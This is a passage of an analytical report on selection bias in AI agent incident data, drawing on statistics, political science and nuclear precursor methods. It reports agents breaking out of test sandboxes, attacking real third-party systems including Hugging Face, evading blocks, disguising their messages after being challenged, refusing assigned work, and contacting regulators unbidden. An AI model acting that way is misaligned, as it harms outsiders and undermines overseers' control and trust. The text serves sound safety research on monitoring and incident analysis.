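| All 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Hit a block | 20 | 400 | 4.8% (20 in 420) |
| Tried an out-of-scope action | 20 | 30 | 40% (20 in 50) |

Someone who collected only the 20 failures would find a block and an attempt in every one, and would have no reason to prefer either as a warning sign. But 41 per cent of harmless runs also include a block, while 3 per cent include an attempt. Harmful runs are therefore about 2.5 times as likely as harmless ones to include a block, and about 33 times as likely to include an attempt. A monitor that stopped every blocked run would interrupt 20 harmless runs for each harmful one. A monitor that stopped runs at the attempt would interrupt 1.5, but would have much less time to act.

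The 20 failures would look exactly the same whether all 980 harmless runs had also hit a block or none had. If all had, the risk of harm after a block would be 2 per cent, the same as for runs overall, and a block would not be a warning sign. If none had, every blocked run would have ended in harm. The collection of failures is therefore compatible with any risk of harm after a block between 2 and 100 per cent.

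A step can even be common among failures and be associated with a lower risk of failure. Suppose the agent asked its operator a question in 12 of the 20 harmful runs and in 784 of the 980 harmless ones. An investigator who saw only the failures would find a question in 60 per cent of them and might suspect that asking questions leads to harm. Yet harm occurred in 1.5 per cent of runs with a question and 3.9 per cent of runs without one.

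The Hugging Face intrusion allows a rough version of this comparison. If 20,000 of the agents in the July test were spread evenly over the tasks, and 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, about 6,000 agents had an impossible one, more than eight for every agent that joined the attack. The even spread is an assumption. Many of the 6,000 may also never have seen the message board, so it is debatable whether they belong in the comparison. Still, an impossible task was evidently a much weaker warning sign than the 700 attackers' stories alone would lead a reader to think.

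### How an incident reaches a database

Lemieux and Abouzeid call their own collection "outcome-selected and disclosure-selected". Selection by disclosure is a separate problem. Even someone who wanted to study only harmful cases would see just those that somebody noticed, recorded and published. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six steps that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database, and the record of 2026 has losses at most of them:

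1. Detection: someone has to be able to notice the harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. A person whom a bank refuses credit may never learn that a model was involved.
3. Recording: a record has to exist and survive. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the package server.
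4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but Lemieux and Abouzeid read its definition as excluding nearly every case they studied.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.
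6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definitions. Kumar and colleagues' registry, for example, leaves out attempts to talk a chatbot into forbidden text unless a concrete security or safety control failed.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at these steps multiply. If a dramatic incident has a 70 per cent chance of passing each step and a quiet one has a 40 per cent chance, about 12 per cent of the dramatic incidents reach the database and 0.4 per cent of the quiet ones, a ratio of nearly 30 to 1. They expect a chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking user to reach the database easily. They consider it very unlikely that the database will include a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, and that the lender replaces before anyone identifies the pattern.

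Missing records of failed attempts probably damage a stage-based account more than any other missing data. As Kumar and colleagues point out, controls that hold are seldom reported. Suppose the operator in the invented example publishes all 20 harmful runs but only 3 of the 30 harmless attempts. A reader would then calculate that 87 per cent of attempts (20 of 23) lead to harm, when the true figure is 40 per cent (20 of 50).

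Disclosure can also create trends in incident data. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The entries covered 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one based on a figure that OpenAI had published about its users and the other on a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. A similar database run by the OECD, once they had removed duplicates and general reports, contained one person in 2024 and four in 2025. Their own estimate of the number of such conversations, based on usage figures, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out between two periods. A constant bias does cancel out, but here one company's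 decision to publish a statistic changed the bias between the periods.

### False links between conditions

Missing cases can distort totals and also create a false link between two factors. In an invented set of 400 incidents, the agent hit a block in half and harmed an outsider in half, with no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. Victims tend to go public, so all 200 incidents with an outside victim reach the database. When there is no victim, the developer decides what to publish, and it publishes the 100 incidents that involved a block, because they offer a lesson about setting tasks, but not the other 100. In the database, an outsider was therefore harmed in every incident without a block but in only half of those with one.

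In the resulting database, 100 of the 200 incidents with a block harmed an outsider, and so did all 100 incidents without one, so blocks appear to protect the public. This misleading pattern is an example of collider bias, which arises when two conditions both influence whether a case gets into the data and the analyst looks only at the included cases.

The false link appears here because either a block or a victim was enough for publication. If each had instead multiplied the chance of publication by a fixed factor, regardless of the other, the odds ratio between them would have been correct, and only their frequencies would have been wrong. An outsider who doesn't know how developers decide what to publish cannot tell which situation applies.

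In Kumar and colleagues' registry, harm rises with autonomy, but this pattern depends on how cases became public. When they reweighted the four levels of autonomy so that each had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares of records with realised harm were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, from the least autonomous systems to the most, and no longer rose steadily. Some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records, so these figures are no better than the unweighted ones as estimates of the true risk. The registry's results also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24 per cent involved realised harm, but the share rises to 40 per cent without the ten largest publishers.

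### What bounds and sensitivity measures can do

In the theoretical paper *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose two tools for incident databases but apply neither to data. One is the economist Charles Manski's bounds, which give the lowest and highest values that the missing cases allow. Suppose that reports miss a share ρ of all incidents and that a share p of the reported ones involved harm. The share of all incidents that involved harm is then (1 − ρ)p if none of the missing ones did, and (1 − ρ)p + ρ if all of them did. The true share lies in this interval, which has width ρ.

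If reports miss half of all incidents, the true share behind the registry's 24 per cent could lie anywhere from 12 to 62 per cent. If they miss nine in ten, it could lie anywhere from 2 to 92 per cent. Comparisons are even less certain because both shares are uncertain. Kumar and colleagues' unadjusted shares were 8 per cent for assistants and 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents, a gap of 46 points. If reports miss more than about 32 per cent of the incidents in each group, the bounds no longer guarantee that fully autonomous agents have the higher share. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, but the known undercounts are not small. Hugging Face's first automated scan, for instance, found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered from the attackers' traffic.

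The bounds are valid but often too wide to support a conclusion. They are mainly useful for working out how complete the reporting would have to be before a pattern could mean anything.

The second tool, the E-value, concerns unmeasured factors. If a condition multiplies the observed risk by RR, an unmeasured factor that fully explained this would have to multiply both the probability of the condition and the probability of the outcome by at least

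RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For fully autonomous agents compared with assistants, RR is about 6.4 and the E-value is about 12. The route of disclosure explains nearly all of this pattern, even though such a high E-value makes it seem unlikely that a hidden factor could. Attacks and failures in use make up 33 of the 59 records of fully autonomous agents and 7 of the 83 records of assistants, a ratio of less than 7. Harm occurred in 83 per cent of the records from those routes and in about 1 per cent of the others, a ratio of more than 60. The E-value describes a factor linked equally strongly to autonomy and to harm. A factor with a weaker link to one can have the same effect if its link to the other is much stronger.

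### The argument in political science

Political scientists had much the same dispute in the 1990s, over studies of revolutions, wars and economic growth. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested a popular explanation of rapid growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all five governments kept workers under tight control, and concluded that this helped the economies grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Across the wider set, repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly on average.

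Geddes then looked only at East Asia, where repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. The region grew at 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing countries by region amounted to choosing them by outcome, even though nobody had picked them for their growth. Collections of AI incidents have a similar weakness, because many of the best-documented cases come from cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off, and a pattern among them may not hold in other work.

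The closest parallel to a stage-based account is Geddes's test of Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolution. In Skocpol's sequence, a foreign military threat pushes officials into reforms, a powerful upper class resists them, the old regime splits, and peasants in self-governing villages rebel. Skocpol based the theory on France, Russia and China, and checked some of the later steps, but not the first, against countries that had no revolution, including Prussia and Japan.

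To test Skocpol's theory of revolution, Geddes found nine Latin American countries that had the kind of upper class and villages the theory requires, and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had cost a country territory or brought an invasion. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a defeat. Only Bolivia, defeated in 1935, had a revolution within that time, in 1952. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since the countries were not a random sample and Skocpol's idea of a threat was broader than a lost war. But a looser definition that included Mexico and Nicaragua would also have added dozens of years in which a country was threatened and had no revolution.

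The choice of when to end the period studied can mislead in the same way. Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's record up to 1961, when inflation had fallen to 10 per cent from 33 per cent two years earlier, that competing groups would eventually learn to control inflation. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. Accounts written in September 2026, just after a summer of break-ins, may likewise treat the most recent peak as the highest stage of a steady escalation.

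King, Keohane and Verba were similarly strict in their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), holding that a study in which the outcome never varies can teach nothing about the outcome's causes. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted much of this warning but described the error more precisely. In their illustration, a line fitted to all the cases has a slope of 0.77, while a line fitted only to cases that score at least 120 on an outcome running up to 200 has a slope of 0.18. A case with a low value of the cause gets into the smaller sample only if other factors were strong enough to raise its outcome to 120, which makes the cause look weaker than it is.

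Geddes had noticed that this is the reverse of the mistake about labour repression. Analysts tend to underrate a cause when they measure variation among the failures and to overrate it when they look for what the failures share. With 18 incidents, one analyst could find that harder blocks did not produce worse harm and dismiss blocks altogether, while another could find a block in nearly every case and blame blocks for all the incidents.

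Collier and Mahoney also concluded that tracing events closely within each case could not cure the bias. More detail explains the chosen cases better without making them typical. The 70,000 messages and files from the July message board show in depth how those agents came to attack Hugging Face, but they still come from one unusual week. Collier and Mahoney did not think that wider comparison was always better, however. If different causes operate in different settings, a researcher may do well to accept some bias in order to compare similar cases. Researchers therefore also have to decide which harmless runs are comparable with a given failure.

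### What failures can establish

Researchers can still test several kinds of claim using only failures. The political scientist Douglas Dion argued in 1998 that selecting cases by their outcome is not a flaw when the claim is that some condition is necessary for that outcome. A counterexample would be a case where harm occurred without the condition, so a collection of failures is the right place to look for one.

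When no harmful run without a block is found, how strongly this suggests that a block is necessary depends on the rival hypothesis. An investigator might start out thinking it equally likely that all harmful runs include a block and that half of them do. If five harmful runs drawn at random all include one, the odds in favour of necessity rise to 32 to 1. If the rival hypothesis is that 90 per cent of harmful runs include a block, the same five runs raise the odds only to about 1.7 to 1. Selective disclosure undermines even this modest result. In the invented set of 400 incidents, the developer withheld 100, all without a block, and another 100 without a block are in the database only because their victims spoke up.

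A single failure can also disprove the claim that a safeguard is sufficient. An agent escaped through the package server on 9 July, so blocking direct connections is not enough to keep agents in, no matter how many other runs ended without an escape.

Studying failures can also reveal explanations that nobody had thought of. Geddes calls studies of this kind ideal for working out in detail how events come about, and says that they identify plausible causes and turn up cases that existing theories cannot accommodate. One such explanation is the agents' mistaken belief about how the scorer would judge them. It may have determined which target hundreds of agents chose, but a survey of ordinary runs would probably not have suggested it. Collier and Mahoney warn about applying an explanation found in extreme cases to all cases. The mistaken belief might explain the intrusion but not why the laboratory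 agent installed a tool against instructions.

### Stage models of radicalisation

Terrorism researchers first based their stages on failures, and later made comparisons with people who stopped short. In 2007 the New York City Police Department published Silber and Bhatt's *Radicalization in the West*, which used the histories of people involved in terrorist plots to describe four stages: pre-radicalisation, self-identification, indoctrination and "jihadization". Silber and Bhatt acknowledged that many people abandon the process but did not study them, so the report could not show how many of those who reached the second or third stage went on to the fourth. Critics objected that its early signs, such as growing a beard or giving up alcohol, described a great many peaceful Muslims. Like the 400 harmless blocked runs, these would be false alarms, but here a false alarm could mean police surveillance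 of an innocent person.

Moghaddam's staircase fared somewhat better. In *Terrorism as a Process*, Lygre, Eid and colleagues (2011) found research support for many of the psychological processes that Moghaddam placed on its floors, but not for the transitions between floors. A model can therefore be right about the processes it describes without evidence that they occur in sequence.

*The Edge of Violence* (Bartlett and Miller, 2012) made a comparison that the stage models lacked, between home-grown terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda in Canada and several European countries and radicals who had not turned to violence. Distrust of government and anger at Western foreign policy were common in both groups, so the grievances in the early stages of the staircase model did little to distinguish them. Excitement, the status that came with taking part, and pressure from friends distinguished the violent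 group more. In this respect, its members look more like the late recruits to the Hugging Face attack, who found a group already at work, than like someone moving through the stages alone because of a private grievance.

A larger comparison, *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (LaFree, Jensen and colleagues, 2018), used a database of American extremists of many ideologies. Violence was more common among those without stable work, with radical friends, with a history of mental illness or with a criminal record. Education, marriage and radical relatives made no clear difference after accounting for the other factors. Most of the useful predictors were circumstances that a person might have for years, in no particular order, so the study identified warning signs but not stages. Its comparison group was also a selected sample, because the researchers could include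 only extremists who had left a public record.

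## What counts as a case that stopped short

Almost all AI agent runs end without harm, but the useful ones for comparison are negative cases, in which the harm could have happened and did not. Lemieux and Abouzeid say their collection documents none. However, the Hugging Face intrusion, which they count as one incident, included agents that understood the attack and did not take part. Those agents count as negative cases if an investigator compares agents instead of incidents.

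### Cases in which the harm was possible

In their 2004 article *The Possibility Principle*, the political scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz argued that a case counts as negative only if the outcome was possible there, and that researchers learn nothing from cases where it was impossible. Researchers cannot test a theory of peasant revolts on a country without peasants, for instance. Under their rule, a researcher includes a case if at least one suspected cause was present, unless the case also had a feature that rules the outcome out.

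An investigator studying break-ins can easily exclude runs in which the model had no tools, because a model that can only return text cannot enter a server. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) cites a study in which violations reached 85 per cent when models had tools and zero when they had none. The zero does not show what the models would have tried. Other harms, such as inventing figures, are still possible without tools, so an investigator has to name the harm before deciding which runs could have ended in it.

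A run with an easy task is harder to classify. On the blocked-route account, an agent that can finish by permitted means has little reason to look for others. The inclusion rule would therefore keep the run only if another suspected cause was present, such as a leaked password within reach. But if an account includes only one cause, the rule keeps only cases that have it, and researchers cannot find out how often harm occurs without it. Agents do go out of scope on tasks they could have completed as instructed, as they did in three of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed. An easy run therefore belongs in the comparison whenever the agent had the means to do harm.

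The most informative run is one in which the model had a route to harm available and did not use it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test, so the 112 runs without an unsanctioned action offered much the same opportunity as the ten with one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed a similar group of 141,006 runs in which the company's models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. This larger search was better for finding missed incidents, but most of its transcripts would make a poor comparison group because the scan found no sign of internet access in them.

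Investigators should use network records to establish what was possible, because the operator may be wrong about it. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. An investigator who relied on the company's documents to apply the exclusion rule would have excluded the runs that ended in break-ins.

### How runs end

An agent may finish its task, stop on its own, be blocked, or run out of time. The examples below include agents that had already broken into a system. These agents failed at the step of going out of scope, but one that then withdraws is a negative case for the next step, persistence.

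| Ending | Example from 2026 | Mainly evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Completed within scope | Seldom published individually | The agent, if it had a chance to do harm |
| Refused | Agents that read the message board and declined to attack Hugging Face | The agent |
| Stopped on recognising a real target | Google's Gemini | The agent, and the clues that gave the target away |
| Stopped well after crossing the boundary | An Anthropic research model | The agent, and the boundary that failed |
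| Tried to stop and could not | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which went on to do harm | Both |
| Blocked | Agents whose malicious code a software maintainer refused | The agent for the attempt, the surroundings for the result |
| Ran out of time | The same Opus 4.6 run, after the harm | Neither |

Companies have little reason to describe an agent that completed its task as instructed, and someone has to check that it did. For example, the agent that invented nine county earnings figures claimed to have found them. Bouke puts unverified claims of completion in a separate category.

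The refusals on the message board are the best-matched negative cases of 2026, because most of the agents there ran on the same model in the same test. One agent wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. A refusal counts as stopping short only if it lasts, however, and another agent that hesitated went ahead after a fellow agent announced that authorisation had arrived. Bouke also cites HopRefusalBench, which tests whether search agents stop when they should. Further searching overturned between 20 and 67 per cent of initially correct refusals, depending on the model.

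Some refusals are not safe stops either. In a stress-testing experiment at Anthropic, one agent declined to invent new forms of misaligned behaviour, and later agents that shared its notebook declined too. Staff noticed only after three days because the performance figures looked normal. Nobody came to harm, but the agents had not handed the decision to a person. Handing over a decision can also be out of scope if the agent chooses the wrong person. In a 2025 test, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media without its operator's permission. Bouke codes this contact as an action outside the permitted scope.

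In evaluations by Irregular, Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. Irregular also built the exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems. Bouke treats Gemini's behaviour as a safe stop, but he also records an effect outside the permitted scope, so Gemini stopped during the intrusions, not before them. He rates the evidence as medium because he could not read all of it first-hand.

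The Anthropic research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application. It ended the attack only after it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic at first counted this among its reasons for "cautious optimism". For its September assessment, it replayed that part of the run repeatedly, and the model ended the attack within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. Collecting stops as proof of a model's good judgement is therefore selecting on the outcome, as is collecting only failures.

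The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop before it had attacked anyone. It had made its own target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address, recognised that the task was now impossible, and entered a command to abort. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also looked for other permitted ways to reach the target, found a path to the internet, broke into a third party's machine, and read one person's private information.

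Bouke distinguishes the probability that an agent tries to stop from the probability that it succeeds. In this run the second probability was zero because the command did not work. That explains why the run continued, but not why the agent spent the rest of it attacking a stranger when it could have done nothing until its budget ran out. This one run cannot show whether a working exit changes what agents do, but experiments can test that.

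A blocked attempt shows that the agent was willing to act and that something outside it prevented the harm. In the UK institute's test, after a maintainer challenged an agent's fake identities, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Lemieux and Abouzeid also describe agents that, in May and June, probed a university library, a public data site and an Australian health agency for weaknesses after ordinary retrieval had gone wrong, but all the probes failed. None of these episodes did any damage, but they should be counted separately from refusals.

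A run that ends because it has used up its time or computing budget is the least informative. Statisticians call such a case censored, like that of a patient who is still alive when a medical study closes. We know that the event had not happened by then, but not whether it would have happened later. Yet 79 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined do not distinguish running out of budget from failing the task.

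### Separating the agent from its surroundings

Bouke expresses the difference between conduct and surroundings in a short equation. For any one attempt,

e = a × b,

where e is the probability that an out-of-scope action takes effect, a is the probability that the agent tries one, and b is the probability that the environment lets it through. A refusal is evidence that a is low. A blocked attempt is evidence that a is above zero and b is below one. If researchers record only whether harm occurred, they learn about the product and cannot tell whether they have a well-behaved agent or a good lock.

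Two studies that Bouke cites show how much it can matter whether attempts are counted as well as successes. In one, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In the other, much smaller study, they attempted one in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Someone who counted only successes would judge the agents in the smaller study far better behaved, although they made attempts in a larger share of runs.

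Only 23 of Bouke's 102 evaluations distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those do so only in part. One study of reasoning effort recorded no unauthorised tool use in 840 runs, but the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so no attempt could have succeeded. The models did probe the rules more often at the highest level of effort.

The separation is imperfect. Bouke points out that *a* also depends on the surroundings, because an agent responds to what it finds and to earlier blocks. So what the agent does after a block is often better evidence about its conduct than the block itself. Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents a limited number of times with a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions. Claude Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block with a similar action. Claude Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone but kept gathering information.

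Published incident reports often omit the information needed to classify how an incident ended. In 13 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the report states that the agent carried on, and in five it does not mention stopping. Only one report says whether the agent had any means of stopping, and only because the means failed. When a second coder classified the incidents without seeing the first coder's answers, the two agreed on safe stopping in 77 per cent of cases (kappa 0.62) but on whether the task was feasible in only 55 per cent (kappa 0.33). Bouke then adopted a stricter rule that coders must record silence as "unknown", never as "did not stop".

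### What stopped the incidents in a public database

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, looked at the surroundings on a larger scale. He had two language models from rival companies independently code 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, and resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed before he applied them to the full set. He kept 1,213 incidents in which the AI system was central to the harm. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, these measures did:

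| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off access | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 incidents that were not stopped. In 340, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority to order it (506 incidents) or the technology to carry it out (126) was missing. By contrast, technology was missing in 30 of 35 incidents involving systems that act over many steps with little supervision. Only two entries in the whole set involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and the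 other was the chatbot Grok, which kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Perez recorded whether someone interrupted a deployed system, often after people had already complained or died, whereas a safe stop is something an agent does within a run. The autonomous systems he studied are also mostly cars and robots, and software agents account for only six of the 30 incidents in which the technology was missing. People and institutions accounted for 87 per cent of the stops, which is a reason for stage-based accounts to record who was in a position to intervene as well as what the agent did.

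It is also hard to tell a stop from a late reaction. Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so he excluded a shopping centre that took its security robots off patrol days after one had run into a child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its driverless tests in 2018, which came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, with a kappa of 0.46, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60 per cent, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

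The 80 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how often harm goes unstopped in general because, as Perez acknowledges, a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. The database includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm but does not label them, so nobody can count them separately.

### Whether near misses share causes with accidents

A near miss is an event that came close to causing harm. Many blocked attempts are near misses, including the one that ended when the maintainer refused the code. A run that stops safely at the first obstacle is not a near miss, because it never came close to harm. The distinction matters when investigators propose studying near misses in place of accidents, as safety engineers have done for most of a century.

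In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He argued that all three came from the same underlying causes, and that a company could prevent serious injuries by dealing with the more common harmless accidents. Safety researchers call this the common cause hypothesis. If it holds for AI agents, operators can learn what leads to break-ins from cases that stopped short of one.

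The hypothesis that near misses and accidents have the same causes does not depend on Heinrich's ratio. The causes could be the same whether near misses outnumber accidents by ten to one or ten thousand to one. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf made this point in 2004 and then tested the hypothesis on British railway data. They sorted the causes of events into 21 types and compared the proportion of each type in events that injured or killed people, events that only damaged property, and near misses. The proportions differed significantly for only three types, which they described as qualified support for the hypothesis.

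Other evidence goes against it. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. This may be partly because careful airlines report more incidents, in which case a rising count of near misses could be a good sign. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, although the site's record on ordinary injuries had looked good. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so managers could learn little from the injury figures about the risk of an explosion.

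Whether a near miss is informative depends on why it fell short. Two agents may try the same break-in with the same stolen password, and one may fail only because the owner had changed the password that morning. The two runs have the same causes up to that point, so the blocked one is nearly as useful to an investigator as the successful one. A run in which the agent recognised that its target was real and withdrew stopped for a different reason, so it helps to explain what prevents harm. Grouping both as "near misses" would hide whether the operator was lucky or the agent was cautious.

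### How nuclear regulators use precursors

Nuclear regulators use events that stopped short in a more disciplined way. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and after about 20 minutes the operators found the problem and closed a backup valve. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not received the warning from Ohio. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

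The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since run a programme that looks for such precursors. Its analysts take a real event, enter the failures that occurred into a model of how accidents develop, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core melt. They class an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. This method lets analysts estimate how much protection was left in the 1977 event, rather than treat it only as a lucky escape.

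The precursors can also be used to check the models. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christine Kukielka, working for the commission, used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe damage to a reactor core would occur about two to five times per thousand years of reactor operation. This was dozens of times higher than the estimate in the government's main safety study of 1975. The nuclear industry disputed their figure as much too high, but the two estimates could still be compared because both referred to the same sequences of failures, and because plant operators had to report events in which the core did not melt.

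Someone with a stage-based account of AI agents could use part of this procedure without estimating any probabilities. They would list every sequence the account allows, then check whether each new blocked attempt or late stop fits one of them. An event that fits none of them would reveal a gap in the account before an accident occurred. The episode in the university laboratory already reveals such a gap in any account that requires every sequence to begin with a blocked task.

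## Counting the runs that did and did not end in harm

Minarick and Kukielka could calculate a rate of precursors because they knew how many years American reactors had operated. For AI agents, the equivalent figure is the number of runs in which an event could have occurred. Incident reports rarely give this number, but the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (August 2026) does. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

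### Ten runs in 122

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been by Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8 per cent describes none of the models, and it would have been different if AISI had divided the runs differently among them. The separate figures are also imprecise. If the runs were independent, nine in 43 would be compatible with a true rate between about 11 and 35 per cent, and none in 44 with a rate of up to about 7 per cent. But those 44 runs are spread across five models, and a model with only nine clean runs could still have a true rate of 28 per cent.

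The ten runs were not independent, either, so they provide less evidence than ten separate events would. According to AISI, most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol run reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed.

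The 8 per cent figure can't be used as a rate for ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and set them a difficult hacking exercise with some faulty prompts. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Each of these conditions may have raised the rate by an unknown amount, so there is no way to correct for them.

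What gets counted matters just as much. Anthropic's first review of its own tests found three break-ins among 141,006 runs, or about 0.002 per cent. Anthropic counted intrusions into real companies, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action. By Anthropic's definition, AISI's count would probably be close to zero.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest settling such choices in advance with one question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. For agents, the question might be how many runs per month in hacking exercises with open internet access involve an attack on a system outside the exercise. The analyst then estimates the events and the exposure separately, from direct records if possible and otherwise from partial sources or expert judgement. If the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, the analyst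 should not give an estimate. Plausible limits of 0.002 per cent and 8 per cent for ordinary use differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, so an analyst who accepted them should not give one.

A single bad case can produce an absurd failure rate if the runs that did not end in harm are left out. Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss from an automated system as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of the harm. They apply this to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They enter $440 million as the expected loss, 0.9 as the probability that a failure causes harm, and $500 million as the severity, and conclude that the probability of failure was 0.98 per release. But $440 million is the loss from the one release that went wrong. If the firm had made 1,000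 releases and the other 999 had cost nothing, the average loss would have been $440,000, and the same formula would give a probability of about 0.001.

### Comparing harmful runs with a sample of harmless ones

Investigators cannot always read every harmless run. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with rare diseases, and often use a case-control study. They compare people who have the disease (the cases) to a sample of people who do not (the controls), counting how many in each group were exposed to a suspected cause. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients with other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the other patients.

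An investigator can compare AI agents' runs in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs ended in harm, as in the earlier example, and the investigator wants to know whether a certain stage is a warning sign.

| Runs | Passed the stage | Did not pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful runs | 18 | 2 |
| All 980 harmless runs | 98 | 882 |
| Sample of 100 harmless runs | 10 | 90 |

The odds that a harmful run passed the stage are 18 to 2, or 9. The odds for a harmless run are 98 to 882, or 1/9, so the odds ratio is 81. The odds ratio is the same in the sample, where 10 harmless runs passed the stage and 90 did not, because sampling divides both 98 and 882 by 9.8 and leaves the odds at 1/9.

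Sampling the harmless runs also loses little precision. A standard 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 19 to 354 with all 980 harmless runs and from about 16 to 401 with only 100. Both intervals are wide mainly because only two harmful runs skipped the stage. Reading more harmless runs cannot change that number, so the investigator would do better to look for more harmful ones.

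The sample cannot give the absolute risk of harm for runs that pass the stage. It contains 28 such runs, and 18 of them ended in harm, but that 64 per cent does not estimate the real risk because the investigator chose how many harmless runs to include. The real risk depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that end in harm. The next table keeps the odds ratio at 81 and changes only the base rate.

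| Base rate of harm | Risk of harm after the stage | Harmless runs stopped for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | about 1,100 |

A monitor that stops runs at this stage could be practical in the first setting and intolerable in the last. So an operator who reads about an odds ratio of 81 in someone else's tests still needs to count how many of their own runs end in harm.

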